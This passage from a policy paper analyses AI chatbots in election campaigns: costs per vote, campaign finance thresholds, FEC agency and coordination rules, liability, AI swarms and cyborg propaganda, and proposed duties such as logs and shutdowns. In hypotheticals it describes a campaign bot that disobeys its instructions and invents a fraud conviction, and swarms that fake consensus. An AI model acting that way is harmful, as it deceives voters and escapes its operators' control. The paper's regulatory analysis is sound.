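Even the top row is a guess, because the experiments did not measure real votes and their effects faded. On the other hand, Defend Our Courts texted undecided people, who may be easier to persuade than committed ones. All of the estimates are far smaller than Taylor's margin of victory.

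Hedrih's review, mentioned in the section on persuasion, found that chatbots cost less per persuaded voter than traditional methods, but the Wisconsin figures don't show a large saving. If a paid canvasser costs $30 an hour in wages and travel and has six proper conversations in that time, each conversation costs $5. That is more than the bot's price by the vendor's count but less than its price by the PAC's. A canvasser at the door may also be more convincing than a text from an unknown number. The $4 million spent on television advertising would have had to change between 10,000 and 30,000 votes to match the bot's cost of $394 or $131 per vote, and it isn't known whether it did.

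The bot may have been a better buy for turnout. If an ordinary text raises turnout by 0.25 percentage points, as earlier research found, 1.17 million texts would bring out about 2,900 extra voters at $29 each. But many of the undecided voters would have voted for Taylor's opponent. A PAC that wanted turnout would have texted Taylor's supporters instead, and it would not have needed AI to do so.

Most of the $84,000 probably paid for delivery and the vendor's margin. The campaign had to text 55 to 110 people to get one conversation, and senders pay for texts that nobody answers. The computing for a chat of ten messages likely costs a few cents. AI has made the conversation cheap, but campaigns still have to pay to find people who want to talk.

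### A supporter with almost no bill

The cost per vote falls when a campaigner can find people without paying to reach them. The retired engineer from earlier sections argues for his party with strangers on social media, using a model on his own computer. Suppose he spends $100 and holds 20,000 conversations over a campaign. If one conversation in 100 changes a vote, he changes 200 votes at 50 cents each. His reach is roughly what Convos reported in Wisconsin, for less than an 800th of the money.

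He might never get that far, because platforms close accounts that behave like bots and most strangers don't want to discuss politics. But if he succeeds, he probably won't have to tell election regulators. In the United States, an individual must report independent spending on federal elections once it passes $250 in a year. Under the UK's Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, as Parliament amended it in 2022, a campaigner who isn't a party must notify the Electoral Commission before spending more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning. The engineer's spending is well under both thresholds.

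Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much. The British threshold would have to fall below £100 to catch him, and it would then also catch a residents' association that printed a few hundred leaflets about a bypass. Registration is a lighter burden than the ban in *Bowman*, but it still involves forms, deadlines and the risk of a fine, and small groups would be the first to give up campaigning.

### Machine work and volunteer time

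Campaign finance law generally excludes the work of volunteers. The British Act excludes services that individuals provide themselves, voluntarily, in their own time and free of charge. American federal rules also exclude unpaid volunteer services and, for unpaid political activity online, the person's use of computers and software. The engineer's social media bot would probably fall within that online exemption.

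His bot could arguably count as volunteer work, since he is unpaid, uses his own equipment, and could have spent the same evenings typing the messages himself. Lawmakers also exempted volunteers partly because people don't want officials to assign a dollar value to a citizen's enthusiasm.

But the exemption for unpaid work is harmless only because people have limited time. A candidate with 500 volunteers usually has more support than a candidate with five, and elections are supposed to measure support. If one person runs 500 copies of a chatbot, that shows only that he has the computing power to do it. The British wording fits this distinction fairly well, because the hours he spends setting up and checking the chatbot are his own services, while its replies arguably aren't. A state could exempt his hours and count the chatbot's output.

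It would then have to put a value on that output. The Venice Commission and ODIHR want campaigns to record in-kind contributions at market price, but AI conversations have several market prices. The table values the engineer's 20,000 conversations in four ways.

| Method | Value |
| --- | --- |
| His own outlay | $100 |
| A hosting company's fee for the same model, at an assumed 5 cents a conversation | $1,000 |
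| The vendor's price in Wisconsin, at $3.94 a conversation | about $79,000 |
| A paid canvasser's time, at $5 a conversation | $100,000 |

Applying the canvasser's rate would value software as if it were a person's work, and would make a hobbyist one of the larger spenders in a local race. The Wisconsin price includes texts he never sent. The hosting fee is the closest to a market price for what he used, and it leaves him well below the British threshold. Market valuation is therefore sound accounting, but it can't restore the old link between spending and reach, because the market price of machine conversation is low.

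The 2020 guidelines also contain a more useful test. If the giver would expect other clients to pay for a service, it counts as a donation at its normal value. If the giver would not normally charge, it may count as personal political activity. The engineer counts as a volunteer under this test, but a consultant who sells texting bots and runs one free for a candidate does not. The candidate would have to declare the service at the consultant's usual rate.

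### Free access to a model

The same test works for AI developers, because they sell access to models as their business. If a developer gives one party free use of a model that others pay for, it makes an in-kind contribution worth the normal price. The Council of Europe's ministers defined a donation more broadly in 2003, as any deliberate act that gives a party an advantage, "economic or otherwise". Read literally, this definition would also include priority support or early access to a better model, though neither has a price to record in the accounts.

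American law bars corporations from contributing to federal candidates, in money or in kind, so a selective gift of this sort could be illegal. A developer can still offer help on neutral terms. In 2018 the Federal Election Commission let Microsoft provide free account security to campaigns because the company offered it regardless of party and for its own commercial reasons. An AI developer that gave every registered candidate the same allowance could make a similar argument, and would also provide the minimum access the Venice Commission wants.

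A free plan that anybody can use isn't a contribution, since its normal price is zero. The same is true of an open-weight model. The rule therefore doesn't cover a great deal of useful AI, but everyone has the same access to it. The change is worth making mainly because it stops a developer from quietly favoring one side, and existing standards on in-kind contributions already support it.

Judging by current bills, such gifts would look tiny in the accounts. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* (2026) found that Collin Allred's Senate campaign reported paying $191.88 for transcription software, a congressional campaign in Washington State reported paying $220.70 for OpenAI software, and a Texas gambling PAC reported paying Anthropic $2,614. The filings show who sold the software and for how much, but the same $220.70 could pay for tidying up a speech or for thousands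 of letters to voters.

### Counting voters as well as money

If spending no longer shows how many people a third party reaches, the law could require third parties to report that number directly. A third party would register once its automated system had sent messages to, say, 10,000 voters during the campaign, regardless of its spending. It would then report how many people it contacted, how many replied more than once, which model it used and what it paid. The report would not need to name any voters. Vendors already keep these records, and a supporter's software can count its own conversations.

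Under such a rule, Defend Our Courts and Clean Water Now would have to report, as would the engineer once he reached the threshold, but a residents' association with a few hundred leaflets would not. Because the rule wouldn't limit what anyone may say or how many voters they may contact, it is easier to defend than a cap under either European or American law.

The rule would need to define a conversation carefully, as the gap between 10,000 and 21,316 conversations in Wisconsin shows. It would have to settle whether a reply of "stop" makes a conversation and whether a person who returns the next day counts again. A regulator could count distinct people and set a minimum of two replies other than an opt-out. The rule should also apply only to automated messages that a system sends to particular people. Otherwise it would cover any comedian whose joke about a minister reached a million viewers.

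The standards partly support requiring third parties to report their automated contacts with voters. The 2020 guidelines call for obligations comparable to those of parties, so that third parties are transparent and accountable, but parties don't report how many voters they contact. To keep the obligations comparable, a state would have to pass legislation requiring parties and candidates to report their automated contacts too. Enforcement would also depend on the regulator's ability to find people who don't register, since those who hide behind false accounts are unlikely to register.

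### AI companies and their investors

The companies that build the models, and their investors, also spend on elections as third parties. Their donations before the 2026 midterms are far larger than any AI subscription in the campaign filings. In Texas alone, AI-linked super PACs had put more than $2.8 million into congressional races by April, according to The Dallas Express.

Campaign finance rules still fit this kind of spending, because it goes largely to advertisements whose cost can be traced, and American law requires super PACs to disclose their donors and payments. But a payment can be disclosed without showing what work it bought. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission against American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs backed by AI investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint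 Says* (2026) reports the allegation that each had directed more than 90% of its spending, together over $10 million so far that year, to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations were registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their official addresses.

The complaint is only an allegation, and campaigns have long paid through intermediaries for ordinary reasons such as bulk buying. But if the complaint is right, the public can't see which firms make the advertisements and send the messages to voters. The same arrangement could hide a texting bot. A filing would list a payment for "media services" to a company at a mail centre, and outsiders wouldn't know whether the money had bought television time or a million bot conversations. If the super PAC itself had to report automated contacts, the bot would be disclosed even if the chain of contractors stayed hidden.

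A developer could also help a candidate at almost no extra cost by quietly instructing its own assistant to present that candidate more warmly. There would be no contractor to name, and the favour couldn't be valued at what a rival would have to pay for the same treatment, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell it. A limit on third-party spending can't restrict this kind of help, however low a state sets it. The Venice Commission's proposed audits could detect it, because auditors would examine the assistant's answers instead of anyone's accounts.

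## Who answers for an AI agent that campaigns

An AI system cannot pay a fine, give up a seat or testify before an election court. If a texting bot invents a scandal about a rival, or keeps campaigning after the polls open, a regulator has to find a person or organisation to hold responsible. Paragraph 16 of the 2024 Declaration calls for specific rules on who is accountable, but the explanatory report does not comment on it.

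In a footnote elsewhere in that report, the Venice Commission notes that the Code did not originally mention accountability. It borrows a description from the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention, under which everyone should know who is responsible for what, and it should be possible to trace a decision back to the person or organisation behind it. The footnote is about the technology that election authorities use, but the description fits campaigns too. Legislators have to settle who answers, and someone has to keep records good enough to identify that person in a particular case. Existing election law is reasonably clear about who answers for human helpers but has little on tracing what a machine did.

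### How election law assigns responsibility

Most electoral systems make a named person responsible for a campaign's money. In the UK, every candidate has an election agent, who handles the spending and the accounts. In the United States, a political committee must have a treasurer and may not raise or spend money while the post is vacant. Third parties answer for their own acts, unless they work so closely with a campaign that the law treats their spending as a contribution to it.

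The rules on ordinary helpers vary more. A British election court held in the Great Yarmouth case of 1906 that a candidate answers for anyone he employs or authorises to win votes, and for an unauthorised helper whose work he knows about and accepts. Even an honest candidate can lose his seat over a helper's offence, because he should not keep what the offence gained him. American campaign finance law has a narrower test based on what the campaign authorised.

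### Software and the American definition of an agent

In American rules, an "agent" is a representative, not an AI system. FindLaw's copy of the regulation defines an agent as "any person who has actual authority, either express or implied" to do certain things for a candidate or party. These include requesting a communication, taking part in decisions about its content, audience or timing, and supplying information that helps someone else produce it.

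Actual authority comes from what the principal tells or signals to the agent, while apparent authority comes from what the principal leads outsiders to believe. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) left apparent authority out of its definition of "agent" in 2002. A court accepted the definition in 2004 but found the reasons for it inadequate, so the FEC justified it again in *Definitions of "Agent" for BCRA Regulations on Non-Federal Funds or Soft Money* (2006). The FEC argued that campaigns depend on many inexperienced volunteers and often don't know what their supporters are doing. It also did not want a donor's misunderstanding of someone's role to lead to an investigation of the campaign.

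Critics described several ways to evade the rule, and the FEC's answers are useful for AI. If a candidate privately tells her fundraising chair to avoid illegal donations and he solicits them anyway, she may still be liable, because she authorised him to raise money. If she forbids something but hints that he should ignore her, the hint gives him implied authority. She also cannot escape liability by deliberately staying ignorant.

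A language model is not a "person" under the statute, which lists individuals, companies, unions, committees and other groups. It therefore cannot be the campaign's legal agent. The best reading is that it is equipment, like an autodialler, and that the messages it sends are the campaign's own. This is stricter than the rule for volunteers, but the FEC's reasoning supports the difference because a campaign chooses its software, can test it beforehand and can switch it off.

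The FEC's point about hints also applies to AI agents. A campaign might instruct its bot to stay truthful while the vendor keeps training it on whichever replies win over the most voters, true or not. The instruction then has about as much force as a prohibition that a candidate announces while hinting that it can be ignored.

The definition fits less well when two AI systems deal with each other. Suppose a campaign's scheduling system answers an email from a super PAC's planning system and mentions which county the campaign is about to abandon. No person with authority conveyed that information. The FEC could close this gap without a special AI rule by stating that it treats a message from a campaign's system as a message from the campaign. In 2024 it declined to write an AI rule for campaign advertisements, noting that its existing rules on fraudulent misrepresentation could apply to deceptive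 AI content.

### The American coordination test

A super PAC may raise and spend without limit only while it stays independent of candidates. The FEC counts an outside group's message as coordinated only if it meets all three parts of a test. The test is in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook, under *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, and the FEC's guide *Coordinated communications* explains it in plainer language.

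1. **Payment.** Someone other than the campaign pays for at least part of the message.
2. **Content.** The message is a broadcast that names a candidate close to the election, or a "public communication" of certain kinds. Examples are one that urges people to vote for a candidate, one that republishes the campaign's own material, and one that mentions a House or Senate candidate in the area they are contesting within 90 days of the vote.
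3. **Conduct.** The campaign and the payer have interacted in one of the ways in the table.

| Conduct | What satisfies it | An example with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request or suggestion | The campaign asks for the message, or agrees when the payer proposes it | A campaign manager asks a PAC to point its bot at students |
| Material involvement | The campaign takes part in decisions on content, audience, medium or timing | A campaign aide edits the instructions of the PAC's bot |
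| Substantial discussion | The campaign conveys private plans or needs that shape the message | The campaign's scheduling system tells the PAC's which county it is abandoning |
| Common vendor | A vendor that served the campaign in the past 120 days uses what it learned there | One vendor's model learns from both clients |
| Former employee or contractor | Someone who left the campaign in the past 120 days brings its information along | An aide takes the campaign's best prompts to the PAC |

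One kind of conduct is enough, even without an agreement between the two sides. If a message meets all three tests, the payment becomes an in-kind contribution to the candidate. Super PACs may not contribute to candidates, so coordination is illegal for them.

Of the tests, an AI bot is most likely to escape the content test, because of how the term "public communication" is defined. The term covers broadcasts, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and other "general public political advertising". It covers internet posts only if somebody pays to place or promote them on another person's site or service. A party could therefore direct every detail of a supporter's unpaid social media bot without meeting the test.

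Texting is harder to classify. A telephone bank means more than 500 identical or substantially similar calls within 30 days, and AI conversations differ from one another in substance. The FEC has held that texts to people who signed up for them are not public communications, but it has not settled whether AI conversations with strangers are.

The closest precedent concerns door-to-door canvassing. In *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024), the FEC allowed a Texas PAC to pay canvassers to visit voters' homes while consulting federal candidates about the programme. The FEC reasoned that advertising normally means paying for access to an audience that someone else has built, such as a newspaper's readers, whereas the PAC itself would choose the homes and control the canvass. It also noted that canvassing involves individual people talking face to face.

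The first reason fits a PAC's texting bot quite well, because the PAC picks the voters and the vendor carries out its instructions. The second plainly doesn't, because a bot that texts a million people is much more like the telephone banks on the statutory list than a person at the door. A regulator would be right to treat it that way. Until one does, a super PAC can reasonably argue that it may plan a persuasion bot with a candidate and pay for all of it.

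Large sums are involved even without AI. Campaign Legal Center's *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing* describes how Turning Point Action, which need not disclose its donors, acknowledged coordinating with Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and reported none of its door-knocking operation of over $100 million to the FEC. CREW (2026), a watchdog group, says it and Campaign Legal Center asked a federal court on 6 May 2026 to set the opinion aside. They argue that the statute already treats any coordinated spending as a contribution. If they win, the loophole for bots would probably narrow too.

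Other countries test for the same relationship differently. In the UK, goods and services that others provide free or cheaply count towards a candidate's spending if the candidate or election agent "directed, authorised or encouraged" their use. Groups that campaign under a common plan must each count the joint spending. These rules would cover a bot more easily because they don't depend on whether a message resembles an advertisement. But they still count only spending, so a bot that costs almost nothing would add little to the total.

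### A bot that disobeys and makes a false claim

A campaign tells its bot to discuss only approved policies. A voter asks about the rival candidate, and the bot falsely replies that he was convicted of fraud.

American law gives the rival little recourse. He can sue for defamation, but as a public figure he must show that the campaign knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is hard when nobody at the campaign saw the message before it went out. His strongest argument for recklessness would be that the campaign kept using the bot after learning that many of its claims were wrong.

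British law comes closer to answering this. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe it. A candidate can lose her seat over a helper's false statement if she or her election agent authorised it or paid for its circulation, or if the court finds that such statements materially helped her win. Parliament wrote this for human helpers, and lawyers could dispute how it applies to software. Still, a campaign that pays a vendor to send every message would struggle to deny that it paid for their circulation, or to claim that it believed a statement it never read.

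Tom Carroll of Convos proposes in Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms* that if AI answers a voter, "the campaign owns that answer" and must correct its mistakes. This standard is sound but incomplete, and vendors like Convos have an interest in placing all the responsibility on their customers. A vendor that trained the model badly or ignored reports of errors should share the responsibility.

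A two-level rule would close the gap. A campaign should have to stop a false claim and send a correction to the people who received it even if nobody was at fault, because otherwise those voters might never learn that the claim was false. Fines and the loss of a seat should depend on fault, such as skipping tests or ignoring complaints, because otherwise one invented sentence among 20,000 conversations could unseat a careful candidate.

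### A supporter's bot that the party knows nothing about

The retired engineer who uses a model on his home computer to argue for his party answers for that work himself. The party does not answer for it under either country's test, because it neither authorised the work nor knew about it. This is the right result, because if parties had to answer for every enthusiast with a chatbot, they would have to police their own supporters, and opponents could pose as supporters to get them into trouble.

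He may even have greater obligations to the FEC than the party does. Under American rules, a person who pays to republish a candidate's campaign material makes an in-kind contribution, even if the candidate had no part in it. That rule could apply to him if his bot copied long passages from the candidate's leaflets. Exemptions for unpaid online activity would probably protect him, though, and the contribution would amount to only a few dollars of electricity.

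The situation changes if the party encourages him. It could publish a set of instructions, invite supporters to load it into their own AI systems, and gain thousands of bots that campaign for it. Each owner would be an unpaid volunteer, and under the American internet exemption none of the messages would count as coordinated.

A party should answer for bots that run on instructions it supplied for that purpose. The British phrase "directed, authorised or encouraged" already covers this idea for spending, and a state could extend it to conduct. If the party had no hand in a bot, it should only have to disown the bot publicly or accept responsibility for it once it learns that the bot claims to speak in its name. The Great Yarmouth principle supports this approach, since a candidate who knowingly accepts help can no longer claim to have no connection with the helper.

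### One vendor for a party and an outside group

A vendor runs a texting bot for a Senate candidate in August and another for a super PAC supporting her in September. The vendor's system learns from the August conversations that nurses respond to an argument about staffing, and the PAC's bot uses that argument from its first day.

The American common-vendor rule covers much of this. Its nine listed services include selecting audiences and developing content, and it applies if the vendor uses information from its work for the candidate that is material to the PAC's message. The PAC then answers for an illegal contribution, but the candidate doesn't unless she took part, for example by requesting the texts. The content test is still hard to meet, for the reasons that apply to all texting bots.

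The greater weakness is the safe harbour for vendors that set up a "firewall". The federal rule describes a barrier, set out in a written policy, to the flow of information between the *employees or consultants* who serve each client. Two teams could follow that policy and never speak to each other, while the model they both use applies what it learned from one client to its work for the other. The vendor loses the protection if specific evidence shows that campaign information got through, but evidence of what a model learned from whom is hard to get.

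Colorado's rule for consultants shared by a candidate and an outside spender is better suited to software. *8 CCR 1505-6* requires the barriers to include physical or technological security measures, and they fail if material private information passes "directly or indirectly". For an AI vendor, that should mean keeping separate memory and logs for each client and not training on one client's conversations for another's benefit during the same election. The vendor could still share general improvements, such as better Spanish, if they came from data unrelated to the race.

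The conversations also produce data with market value. The Texas PAC acknowledged that its canvass data was a marketable asset, and the FEC concluded that giving it to a federal candidate below market value would be a contribution. A bot's record of what voters care about is the same kind of asset, whether the vendor delivers it as a spreadsheet or as a model trained on it.

### Thousands of accounts and one operator

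A single operator may run thousands of invented people on social media. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) calls this a malicious AI swarm, defined as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

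Older bot networks could be detected because they posted the same words at the same times. A swarm would avoid this pattern because each persona could have its own habits and vocabulary. Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about "synthetic consensus." People change their opinions partly based on what others seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent voices can persuade them even if no single argument does. The operator could also use the personas to harass a candidate or journalist in a way that looks spontaneous.

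Much of this is projection, which the researchers distinguish from what they have observed. The best-measured earlier operation, Russia's on Twitter in 2016, reached few people. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this limited reach and effect to the limits of human labour, which AI removes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risk in Africa, describes swarms as a plausible escalation whose full capabilities are still emerging. It suggests that gaps in languages and training data may hold back fully autonomous operations there.

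The operator can be held responsible for all the accounts if someone can identify her. If she works for a party, the party is responsible too. It is harder to say what she has done wrong, because each message may be true and running the accounts on a home computer costs too little to reach most reporting thresholds. In the EU she would probably have to disclose that each account is an AI, but a voter who sees forty labelled bots still wouldn't know that one person runs them all.

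Election law lacks a rule requiring people to disclose when they control multiple automated accounts. Every automated account in an operation should carry the same identifier and the number of accounts that share it. A label such as "One of 3,000 accounts run by the same person" would show readers that the accounts are not independent. A state could enforce this rule without judging any opinion.

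Schroeder and colleagues similarly want platforms to look for unusual coordination instead of false content, with the detection subject to public audit. They concede that grassroots movements also act in sudden bursts, and that attackers will learn to imitate those movements. They don't consider proof of humanity a complete solution, because millions of people lack identity documents, hackers can take over verified accounts and dissidents need anonymity. They prefer a compromise of verified but anonymous accounts.

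### Real people who post what a machine wrote

Swarms use invented people, whereas what *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls "cyborg propaganda" pairs real people with AI-generated text.

An organiser sends an instruction through an app, for example to oppose a tax bill. An AI system turns it into a post for each participant, using that person's past posts and background, so a student and a retired accountant receive different texts in voices similar to their own. Each participant approves the post with a couple of taps. The system then tracks reactions and uses the most successful wording in the next round. Some apps reward participation with points or money, or ask users to report the political leanings of friends and neighbours.

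The components of an AI agent that campaigns already exist. Kunst and colleagues cite Act.IL, an app for coordinated posting that ran until 2022, and leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy about campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. Their closest example for ordinary elections is LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes unique comments for users to post from their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. It is much less clear how widely campaigns use such tools or whether the tools change votes.

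Defenders can compare it to a trade union, because individuals whom algorithms ignore pool their influence. It also lets people who find writing difficult express views they really hold. Kunst and colleagues take this defence seriously but set four conditions: poorly funded groups can get the tools on similar terms, participants can see who directs and funds the message, participants can substantially change the text, and the organiser is identifiable. They conclude that the commercial systems meet none of them. In their account, the deception is mostly in hiding the organiser, since the posters are who they say they are.

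This is persuasive as an argument for disclosure. A reader who sees a neighbour's post about the tax bill assumes the neighbour decided to write it. Knowing that a party's app prompted 5,000 similar posts that morning would change how much weight to give it, even if the neighbour agrees with every word.

Kunst and colleagues would make hubs register as political action committees or their equivalent. They propose three criteria, all of which a platform must meet:

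- it generates, substantially drafts or selects what users post
- it steers users through a central instruction that determines timing and targets
- it receives payment from a political actor for doing so.

The criteria work well on some easy cases. About ten million Americans have used the chatbot Resistbot to write to elected officials, according to Schneier on Security. It helps with drafting, but users decide what to ask for, so it fails the second criterion. An app that only schedules posts people wrote themselves fails the first.

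The payment criterion is a mistake, however, because nobody pays a party that builds its own hub or a wealthy supporter who runs one for free. The EU Political Advertising Regulation has the same gap for in-house work. And a vendor with ten clients is not really a political committee, since it has no cause of its own. It would be simpler to put the duty on whoever issues the instructions. The party, PAC or individual behind the hub would register once the hub had more than a certain number of participants and would publish its instructions and funding, and the vendor would keep records.

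The participants should not have to register. Kunst and colleagues designed their proposal to protect them, and that protection is the strongest part of the design. A short note on the post, such as "written with the Berg campaign's app", would tell readers what they need to know.

Kunst and colleagues think US states could act soonest, because deadlock at the FEC makes federal action unlikely and the First Amendment leaves more room for rules about funding than for rules about speech. They consider the idea a medium-term prospect in the EU, where national campaign finance laws differ and usually lack a coordination test.

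### When nobody claims the agent

Sometimes investigators cannot trace an agent to anyone they can hold responsible. An operator may use stolen accounts and a downloaded model, live abroad, or lose interest and leave a bot running on a rented server.

AI agents that campaign with no one answering for them are rarer than headlines can suggest. *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) reported on a group launched in New Hampshire in September that planned to use AI to boost minor candidates who would draw votes from Republicans in Senate races. A registered super PAC must have a treasurer, so someone answers for it whatever its software does. So far, agents have lacked an identifiable principal because a person avoided registration or failed to shut them down, not because the software became independent of everyone.

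When no one can identify who is behind an illegal bot, the candidate it helps should answer for it only if she knew about it and accepted its help. If benefiting were enough to make her responsible, anyone who wanted to ruin a candidate could set up an illegal bot in her favour and wait for the court to remove her.

When no operator can be identified, the practical alternative is to act on the agent. A platform, messaging company or server host that finds such a campaign could notify the account and suspend it unless someone comes forward within a short time, perhaps 24 hours in the last weeks before a vote. That person could give their name confidentially to the election authority. This wouldn't punish the culprit, but it would stop the activity without making a bystander responsible. Anyone mistaken for a bot would need a quick way to appeal, since Schroeder and colleagues warn that false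 accusations of being a bot can be used as a weapon.

### Duties for campaigns that use agents

Lawmakers could attach six duties to AI agents that campaign, and they differ a good deal in value.

Requiring a named responsible person is the most useful and least expensive measure. It extends the duties of the election agent and the treasurer to cover the AI agent. The named person should understand what the system may do and be able to stop it immediately at any hour, since it also runs at night. A third party would name someone once its automated messages passed a threshold.

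Registration makes sense for an operation but not for each copy of a model. A technician can change the number of copies in seconds, so a register of individual agents would quickly go out of date. One entry per operation could list the responsible person, the principal, the vendor, the channels and the dates.

Identifiers link what a voter sees to the register. A short code in the opening message or account profile would be enough. For a private supporter, the public entry could show only "individual, not connected to a party", with the name withheld. Identifiers won't stop people who decide to break the law, but a missing code would give platforms a reason to look more closely.

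**Action logs** record the agent's messages, the instructions in force at the time, the voters it selected, any purchases and any human approvals. Without them, nobody could tell whether the false fraud claim came from the campaign's instructions or the vendor's training, or whether the model made it up. A careful campaign could defend itself by using the log to show what it told the system to do. Carroll, writing in Campaigns & Elections, also calls for records that staff can review, so vendors would struggle to argue that the idea is unworkable. The logs would create a privacy risk because they would hold thousands of voters' political views. A campaign should store contact details separately from conversations and delete both once the period for challenging the election ends, unless someone has brought a case.

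**Spending caps in the software** can stop agents from buying advertising beyond a legal limit, so that an accountant doesn't discover the breach afterwards. A single cap has to cover the whole campaign. Suppose three agents check the budget at the same moment, and each sees $1,000 left and buys $900 of advertising. The campaign has overspent by $1,700 even though every agent obeyed its own cap. A shared account that reserves the money before each purchase solves this, as is ordinary practice in banking. The cap does not limit conversations, which cost too little to reach it.

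**Shutdown for election silence** is easier for software than for people, who may forget to stop. France, for example, bans electronic campaign messages and serial phone calls to voters, automated or not, from the start of the day before the vote. But some French overseas territories vote a day earlier, so one switch for the whole country would be wrong. Messages that a vendor queued on Friday evening may also arrive on Saturday, after the ban begins. If a voter replies during the silence to a text she received before it, the bot should send only a fixed answer saying that the campaign has ended and where to find official voting information. It should still accept a request to stop.

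Countries without a silence period, including the United States, don't need that last duty, but every campaign that uses an agent to contact voters needs to be able to shut it down.

### Cost and ordinary participation

The main objection about cost is that the burden of these duties is mostly the same whatever a campaign's size. A presidential campaign would hardly notice it, but a council candidate who spends $200 on AI software could spend more time on the forms than on campaigning. This matters for equality of opportunity because Schneier on Security predicts that AI will make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats.

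Vendors can do much of the compliance work. A company can build logs, identifiers, a shared budget and a timed shutdown once and supply them to every customer. The candidate would fill in one form naming herself as the responsible person. A campaign that runs its own downloaded model would have more work to do, so small operations should be exempt from every duty except disclosing that an AI is writing and correcting false claims.

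A more serious objection is that these duties could burden ordinary political participation. People already use AI to write letters to representatives, translate leaflets and polish posts, and none of that should require a log or a code. Kunst and colleagues similarly warn that a measure they propose, limiting how fast people can post AI-written text, could burden non-native speakers and people who have difficulty reading or writing. A workable boundary is to apply the duties only when a system sends messages, or chooses who gets them, without a person reading each one, and only above a threshold such as 10,000 voters. The duties would then not apply to someone who asks a chatbot for help and posts the result herself.

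Even then, a register of people whose software campaigns for a cause is also a list of activists. Schneier on Security describes governments' use of AI to monitor and punish political speech as a more ominous threat to elections than deepfakes, and cites the Trump administration as a possible example. The Venice Commission similarly warns that authorities might use digital tools to control opposition parties while leaving the governing party alone. An independent election authority should therefore keep the names of private supporters confidential, release them only when a court is investigating a specific breach, and delete them after the election. Where no such authority exists, the state should publicly register only parties, candidates and organised groups, and accept that some supporters' bots will go unrecorded.

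## Bans and freedom of expression

A campaign that has to name a responsible person or keep a log can still use its AI system to say what it likes. A ban takes that freedom away, so a state needs a much stronger reason to impose one. Human rights treaties define which reasons are good enough, but courts vary widely in how strictly they apply these standards. The European Court of Human Rights upheld a year-round ban on political advertising on television, while a federal judge in California struck down a ban on deceptive AI videos of candidates.

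### The test for restricting speech

Article 19 of the International Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any medium. In General Comment 34 (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee explained how far states may limit it. Article 10 of the European Convention has much the same structure. A state that wants to restrict campaign bots has to satisfy four requirements under either treaty:

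1. Basis in law. A campaign must be able to tell in advance whether its bot would break the rule.
2. Legitimate aim. Both treaties list the permitted aims, such as public order and other people's rights. Fair elections are not on either list by name, but the European Court of Human Rights treats the protection of democratic debate as protecting "the rights of others".
3. Necessity. The state needs evidence of a real problem that the rule would reduce. The European court calls this a "pressing social need".
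4. Proportionality. The rule must not suppress more speech than the problem justifies, which means looking at milder rules and at the other ways a speaker can reach people.

The Venice Commission repeats these requirements in paragraph 21 of the 2024 Declaration. It also warns that a state's duty to protect elections must not lead to "undue state intervention" (paragraph 20) and calls for an independent and impartial body to impose any sanctions, with an effective right of appeal (paragraph 22).

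Courts and human rights bodies differ most over whether a state may ban speech when a milder rule might be enough. The Human Rights Committee requires the least intrusive measure that could achieve the aim. American courts are at least as demanding when a law singles out speech by its content. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would serve it. The European Court of Human Rights can be more lenient, as it was in *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom*, when it upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio.

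### A television ban that survived

The leading European judgment on banning political advertisements is the European Court of Human Rights' *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). In 2005, a British group that campaigns against the commercial use of animals made a 20-second television advertisement showing a girl in chains inside an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that vetted television advertisements refused to clear it because the group's aims were mainly political and the Communications Act 2003 forbids political advertising on radio and television. The ban applies all year, to campaign groups as well as parties. People could still watch the advertisement on the internet.

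The Court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. In 2001 it had ruled against a very similar Swiss ban, and Ó Fathaigh (2013), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, argues that the majority departed substantially from its earlier decisions and introduced a new way of reviewing blanket bans. The judges looked mainly at how carefully the legislature had weighed the ban, and less at its effect on this particular group. Their main reasons were:

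- Parliament had studied the ban in detail, considered the Swiss ruling and passed the Act without a dissenting vote. Two British courts had then examined it.
- The ban covered only paid political advertising on radio and television. The group could still use newspapers, posters, leaflets and the internet, and take part in broadcast discussions.
- A looser rule would have been easy to evade, since rich organisations could set up campaign groups as fronts.
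- European states had no common approach. Of the 34 that the Court reviewed, 19 prohibited paid political advertising in some form.

The majority wrote that the central question was whether Parliament had acted within its discretion, and that the existence of a less restrictive rule did not settle it. Five of the dissenters objected that careful law-making cannot lower the standard for restricting speech. They distinguished making debate fairer from excluding people from it, and thought the ban shut out the small groups that Parliament wanted to protect.

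The group had also argued that it made no sense to exempt the internet. The Court replied that broadcasts have an immediate and powerful effect on people at home, whereas internet users choose what they look at, so online information lacks "the same synchronicity or impact". The judges also saw no evidence of a serious enough shift in influence from broadcasting to newer media in the UK. That was a finding of fact in 2013, and a state could try to show that the facts have changed.

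### Conversation compared with broadcasting

A texting bot does not fit the Court's description of the internet well. It contacts voters who have not sought it out, on a phone they probably keep within reach at home. Voters choose whether to answer, and few do, but those who have a conversation are likely to change their opinions more than they would after seeing an average advertisement.

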